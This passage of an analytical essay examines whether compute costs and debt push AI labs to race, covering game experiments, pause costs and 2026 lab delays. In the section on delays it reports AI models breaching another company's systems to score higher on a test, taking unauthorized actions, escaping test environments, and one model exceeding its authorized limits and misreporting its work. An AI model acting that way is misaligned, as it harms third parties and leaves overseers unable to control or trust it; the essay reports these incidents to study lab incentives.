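| Safe throughout, like the rival | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe throughout, like the rival | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Unsafe throughout, against a Safe rival | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Unsafe once, against a Safe rival | 109 | 103 | 99 |

At the two higher risk levels, two players who race all the way do much worse than two who stay safe. But a player who takes a single risk against a trusting rival wins the whole prize while giving up little, because a lead of half a step is worth as much as a lead of five steps.

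Fernández Domingos and Han compared the 60 and 90 percent groups, as they had announced in advance, and found no difference in how often people chose Unsafe. People's general taste for risk did not predict their choices either. The pull of the small lead is almost as strong at 90 percent as at 60, which may explain why the groups did not differ.

The result in the title came from later, exploratory analysis. The clearest pattern was that players copied their opponents. Among players who had just chosen Safe in a level race, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. The effect of falling behind was weaker. After both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead cut their odds of choosing Unsafe next by about a quarter, but this was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Players who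 had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again when they were ahead.

The experiment also gave everyone a rival, so it cannot show how people would have behaved without one. Even alone, they would have had a reason to choose Unsafe rounds, which paid more. Only the player who took the risks could suffer a setback, whereas in Gan's model one lab's accident ruins everyone. The finding that people copy a rival's risk-taking fits Fudenberg and Koh's middle range well, but it comes from a race that lasted minutes and had small stakes.

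Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same game and compared their choices with the published human results. They also ran races with three to five players. Before interpreting the choices, they tested whether the models understood the game. The models often recalled the rules but lost track of the race or miscalculated the expected payoff. Supplying the correct arithmetic, or just changing the required answer format, could change a model's later choices.

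AI models with similar overall rates of Unsafe play responded differently to risk, to their opponents and to being behind. Adding competitors had no consistent effect, whereas in Gan's model it makes each lab race harder. The results are weak evidence about companies, and the researchers apply them only to the models and prompts they tested. The experiments are still a useful warning against using simulated players to predict an AI race, because a player may make a plausible choice despite misunderstanding the game.

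### Where past spending comes in

No lab in these models races because of what it has already spent. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies pay nothing to develop AI, and in Gan's, labs get more compute over time without borrowing. Tan's *The Suicide Region* does include the cost of investment. Under option theory, a company facing great uncertainty should wait, as in Mackley's example of building a phone network, yet the United States and China are speeding up. Tan models a race in which moving first is valuable and failure can lead to losses far larger than the money invested. RAND, an American research institute, also concludes from a model of rival countries that incentives will continue to favour acceleration.

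Past spending can still matter because it leaves behind resources such as compute. In Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues' model, giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner. With few companies, it can also make AGI safer, because each can do more safety work as well as move faster. With many companies, it makes AGI more dangerous, so overbuilding would be a bigger worry in a crowded race.

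Past spending may also leave labs in debt. Suppose each of Gan's three labs has borrowed half of what it would be worth without the prize. If a lab loses the race, its owners keep only half as much as before, so the prize grows from a half to two-thirds of what they get if it wins. The threshold for slowing down rises from 0.0825 to about 0.1075. At that level, the labs put every chip they can into capability research, as they do when there are four labs, and the chance of catastrophe rises from 75 to 81 percent. The lenders would lose their money in a catastrophe but don't choose the speed, which is the risk-shifting problem again.

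Fudenberg and Koh find that when danger grows as AI gets further ahead of safety, companies that care less about the distant future are more likely to race. Debt that makes a lab impatient would therefore make it more likely to race under the same conditions.

### What a pause costs

A lab that pauses capability research can still use its chips to serve customers or do safety research. According to Kahn, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and $2.4 billion on computing to serve customers in the first half of 2026, and took in $16.28 billion from those customers. If customers had used a tenth of the research computing and brought in the same revenue per dollar of computing, Anthropic would have earned another $6.6 billion in revenue.

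That rate is optimistic because extra capacity would probably go to less eager customers. Still, Anthropic has had to turn to expensive short-term compute to meet its needs, and *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes software that lets the company spread work across Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) quotes a filing that describes the company's compute as "a single, fungible pool". The filing also warns that some leased infrastructure may not suit Anthropic's needs if they change. Gan calculates that a lab spending as much on research as Anthropic does can fund safety work more cheaply by taking compute from capability research than by taking it from customers.

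The larger cost is what happens to sales afterwards. Take a lab with revenue of $17 billion a quarter, $70 billion of compute payments due over the next year and $21 billion of other costs, which is roughly Anthropic's position after the third quarter. Suppose its revenue would grow by 20 percent a quarter, but a six-month pause stops all growth for two quarters. All the figures are in billions of dollars:

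| Over the next 12 months | No pause | Six-month pause |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 110 | 79 |
| Compute payments | 70 | 70 |
| Other costs | 21 | 21 |
| Left over | +19 | −12 |

The pause costs the lab $31 billion of revenue in the first year. The compute payments are the same in both columns, so they do not add to that loss, but the lab still has to make them while its sales are flat. If four-fifths of its compute had been used for research, the pause would free about $28 billion worth of compute. The lab could give half of that to safety research and sublet the rest at half price, which would bring in $7 billion and cut the shortfall to $5 billion.

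The lab's position would be harder to recover. At the end of the year, its quarterly revenue would be about $24 billion instead of $35 billion, and it would stay almost a third lower for as long as the lab remained six months behind. Customers might also leave for good. If rivals paused too, customers would have fewer places to go, so the same six months would cost each lab much less.

Some contracts make a pause easier to pay for, such as Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX, which can be ended with 90 days' notice. The price agreed in May 2026 was $1.25 billion a month, according to the SpaceX filing that Willison (2026) quotes. At that price, a lab that gave notice on the first day of a six-month pause would save three months' rent, or $3.75 billion, but would have to find replacement machines when it resumed. The five-year chip lease that Epoch AI describes would make a pause much harder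 to pay for, because the rent repays the lenders who bought the chips.

Anthropic's cash and short-term investments could cover the $12 billion shortfall about eleven times over. A lab with the same contracts and only $10 billion in the bank would run out of money before the end of the year, unless it could sublet its machines, sell shares or persuade its suppliers to wait for payment.

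## What AI companies have done when safety called for delay

Anthropic and OpenAI have each promised cloud companies more than $100 billion, and in 2026 both still held back models or stopped training for safety reasons. They chose these delays themselves:

| When | Company | What it held back | For how long | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | Release of Mythos, its most capable model | Nine weeks | Too good at getting past cyber defences |
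| Summer | OpenAI | Training and testing of its most capable models | Temporarily | A model had broken into other companies' systems |
| Summer | Anthropic | Some training, and cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | Several weeks for the training | Its models had taken unauthorized actions |
| September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | For good, with a later model in November | Worse than its predecessor in two safety tests |
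| Autumn | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Until its misuse filters improve | Filters below the standard it wants |
| November | Anthropic | Training of its next model | At least six weeks | Better security and alignment first |

### Withholding Mythos

Anthropic said on 7 April that Mythos was too powerful to release to the public, according to The Next Web. It had announced a $50 billion investment in computing five months earlier, so it had good reason to want new products to sell. It waited until 9 June to release Fable 5, a model of the same class. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic then changed course after critics found that it was quietly downgrading certain requests.

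The delay doesn't seem to have cost Anthropic much. Its revenue more than doubled in that quarter, although its best model was off the market for most of it.

The US government imposed other delays that month. It took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days (Parekh 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI*). It also asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages and approved access customer by customer (Stan 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*). Neither company chose these delays, so they are not evidence of how either one weighs safety against its bills.

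### Stopping after break-ins

In July, an OpenAI model that was trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported early evidence that Astra, a model it was about to launch, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety rules. OpenAI later confirmed this in *Path to Astra*, which explains that a model at that level needs stronger safeguards.

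Anthropic had similar trouble. It disclosed three incidents in July and stopped outside testers' cybersecurity evaluations of its unreleased models, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic also paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Gizmodo reported that the company had moved around 150 product engineers to other work in response, and that it had restarted its internal tests but had not said when outside ones would resume.

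These pauses are weaker evidence of restraint than they look, because a company whose model has just broken into someone else's computers has commercial reasons to stop and fix the problem. Customers may not trust its next model otherwise. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions". He also thought the companies still lacked serious preventative controls, which the extra time was meant for putting in place.

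### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

The GPT-6.1 Astra case is more informative because the problem came up in tests before release. OpenAI had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October. On 28 September, it confirmed that it would not release the model (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had become more persistent in finishing tasks, but that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorized behaviour (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model did worse than its predecessor in two tests, one of whether it stayed within the limits of what it was authorized to do and the other of whether it accurately reported what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

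OpenAI was under heavy financial pressure, having promised Amazon alone more than twice its yearly revenue. It still did not release this finished model, so commitments on this scale do not make it impossible to abandon one.

OpenAI may have given up little by holding the model back, though. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, so customers may have waited only a month or so longer than planned for an upgrade. A coding assistant that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did is also a bad product, so OpenAI might have held the model back even if it cared only about sales. The timing may also have helped OpenAI, since AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day.

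### Anthropic's autumn delays

Amodei (2026) explained Anthropic's latest delays in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November. The company moved the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text and other data. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well it follows people's intentions and values. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei writes that no safety or security incident prompted the delay, and calls six weeks "very substantial" when American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

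Two other delays affected models that Anthropic had already trained. It paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better classifiers, which are filters that detect attempted misuse. It also limited its own employees' use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei calling these delays "costly" and saying that the company could wait longer if it was not satisfied by January.

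Some readers doubted that the training delay was a real sacrifice. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on the later stages anyway. Another pointed to sacrifices that are harder to fake, such as moving researchers to safety work. Anthropic had already transferred dozens of technical staff and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Those moves are better evidence of sacrifice than the gap between training runs, because outsiders don't know what schedule the company would otherwise have kept.

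The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose worked example Gan used, estimated how long the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives a median of two to three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is so small because Anthropic did not stop its other research. A company that postpones one large training run but keeps improving its methods will start the run later, but with better methods.

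The same estimate suggests that the delay reduced Anthropic's technical lead only slightly, so the delay is weaker evidence that the company will accept large losses for safety. But the next model could still reach customers six weeks late, and the pause on releases directly reduces sales.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to help develop the next one. Lifland expects this to matter more than the training delay. By Lifland's estimate, if Anthropic kept it up while AI takes over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model, so they are not independent.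 The wait has a limited effect for much the same reason as the training delay does. Researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees only in part. He thinks Anthropic sometimes accepts a short-term loss to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes force its decision.

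### Promises the companies loosened

Anthropic made all these delays after loosening its safety policy. Early in 2026 it dropped a promise to stop training models that crossed certain danger thresholds. It now says it will put safeguards in place and publish its safety evaluations, PC Gamer reported. The Next Web describes the new version as a commitment to match competitors' safety efforts rather than exceed them. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it made little sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead."

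Anthropic argued that the world could end up less safe if one careful developer paused while careless ones carried on. It made a similar case in a report published in June, according to a summary by Fudan University. It argued that a lab that stopped alone would fall behind without achieving much, so a pause should cover well-resourced labs in several countries and include ways to check that they comply.

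The argument is reasonable and has some support from Gan's model, in which a lab that holds back alone achieves about a quarter of what a common rule would. It is also convenient for a company under financial pressure, which can nearly always point to a competitor that has not slowed down.

In 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* had already accused the company of retreating from earlier promises. The article also quotes an unnamed senior safety researcher at a leading AI company, who said in early 2024 that voluntary rules would work only until AI came close to human level, when competition would override them.

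A promise to stop matters most when stopping is expensive. Without one, a company can delay when it has plenty of cash and carry on when it doesn't. The 2026 delays show that Anthropic will slow down by several weeks when it judges that wise, but not what it would have done if the old rule had required it to stop for a year.

OpenAI's handling of Astra supports the case for written rules. Its framework defined the "Critical" level before any of its models reached it, so the company had to explain publicly how it would meet the requirements.

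### The White House accord and calls for common limits

In a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked the whole industry to slow down and warned of a race to the bottom "spurred by commercial incentives". Parekh writes that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had dissented two days earlier. Nvidia sells chips to all of them, so it has the most to lose if they buy fewer.

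The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also from September, was one result of this pressure for common rules. Amodei credits it with recommending steps like Anthropic's embedded evaluators, outside experts with roughly the same access to a company's models as its employees. Such evaluators could help labs notice when rivals speed up, but they do not limit how fast labs move, and Amodei does not mention the accord setting such a limit.

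Two months later, Amodei and OpenAI were both still asking for a limit, which suggests that the accord had not imposed a binding one. Amodei wants a law that would make every lab wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor. The law would also let the government block training runs or releases that posed an unacceptable risk. Lifland estimates that the wait would delay the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarizes OpenAI's proposal, which would require labs to prove that their safeguards work each time their models pass an agreed level, but does not set the levels.

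Anthropic will wait 14 days on its own but thinks everyone should have to wait 60 to 90. The difference is a rough measure of how much competition matters to the company.

Lifland would prefer to limit how much compute a lab may use for AI research. Such a limit might also be easier on a company with large compute commitments. The company would still have to pay for its chips, but it could use more of them to serve customers, whereas a company barred from releasing its best model has less to sell.

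### Signs of financial pressure

The companies mostly explain their reluctance to slow down by pointing to rivals. Kaplan talked about competitors, and OpenAI said its pause in training and testing hurt its competitive position. Neither mentioned lenders or suppliers. This is only weak evidence that debt plays no part, since executives would not want to say publicly that they released a model early to pay data centre rent.

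Amodei came closer in an earlier interview, when he said that proposing even a slight slowdown put "many trillions of dollars of capital" against him. He was explaining why he thought a general pause was impossible, and he meant the capital of investors across the industry who would lose from one. A lab with no debts would face that political pressure too.

Some former staff also think Anthropic is moving too fast. Jacob Coxon, who resigned over safety, spoke to more than 100 protesters outside its San Francisco offices on the day its shares began trading, Nolan reports. Several prominent safety researchers have also broken with the company, and some of them argue that it has pushed the industry closer to AI that improves itself. Their complaint is about where the race is heading. If one of them described a particular test the company cut short to meet a sales target, that would be stronger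 evidence of financial pressure.

Under Anthropic's chip lease, described earlier, the loans depend on the delivery of chips, so a late model would not delay the next instalment. But Anthropic owes rent whether or not it has a new model to sell, so a six-week delay would cost little, while a long one would be expensive.

The November delay did not drive down Anthropic's share price. The shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened that morning, according to Nolan. Parekh, citing Reuters, puts the early rise at about 8 percent, to $98.85. A few days earlier, the shares had dipped below their initial offering price of $83. If shareholders had thought that six weeks without pretraining would seriously hurt the company, the price should have fallen.

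This is only one morning's trading, and the shares had been on the market for less than two weeks, too short a time to establish how they normally move. Rumours over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption may also have led some investors to buy shares. Others may have liked the idea of a law that slowed Anthropic's competitors as well.

### Could a poorer lab have done the same?

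Anthropic had committed to hundreds of billions of dollars of compute when it postponed its training run. But *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company's savings at the end of September were almost twice what it owed over the following year, and that its first public share sale raised another $81 billion in November. A company with this much cash can therefore delay despite enormous commitments.

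It is harder to judge whether commitments make delays shorter or rarer, because all six cases come from two companies and there is no comparison group. The list includes only delays the companies announced, so it would miss a lab that quietly shortened its safety tests because a payment was due.

A fair test of whether compute bills make labs hurry would compare companies that had the same problem but different finances. The summer of 2026 nearly provides one, because models from Google and Meta also escaped their test environments, according to CyberScoop. Both companies can pay for their computing partly with advertising revenue, so if compute bills do make labs hurry, Google and Meta should have paused for longer than OpenAI and Anthropic did. Longer pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic would be evidence against this, though the comparison is fair only if the incidents were about equally serious.
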